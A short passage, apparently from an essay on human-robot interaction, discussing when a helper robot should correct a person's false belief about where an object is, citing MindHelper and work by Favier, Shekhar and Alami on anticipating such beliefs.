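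Before the speaker opens the container, she needs to learn both that the object isn't there and where it is. Once she has seen that the container is empty, she needs only the new location. A listener who corrects her while doing something other than what she asked also has to explain why.

The robot in *MindHelper* waits until after the mistake. Waiting is safe only if the speaker will notice the mistake before it does harm.

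The earliest chance to correct a speaker comes before she gives the command. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) note that robots mostly deal with a harmful false belief after it has arisen, and they extend a planning program so that the robot can anticipate the belief. A robot that has to rearrange someone's tools could wait until she is there to watch, or tell her about the change when she comes back. If the carpenter's colleague had told her about the swap as she walked in, she would have asked for the blue toolbox, and her helper would not have had to work out which one she wanted.
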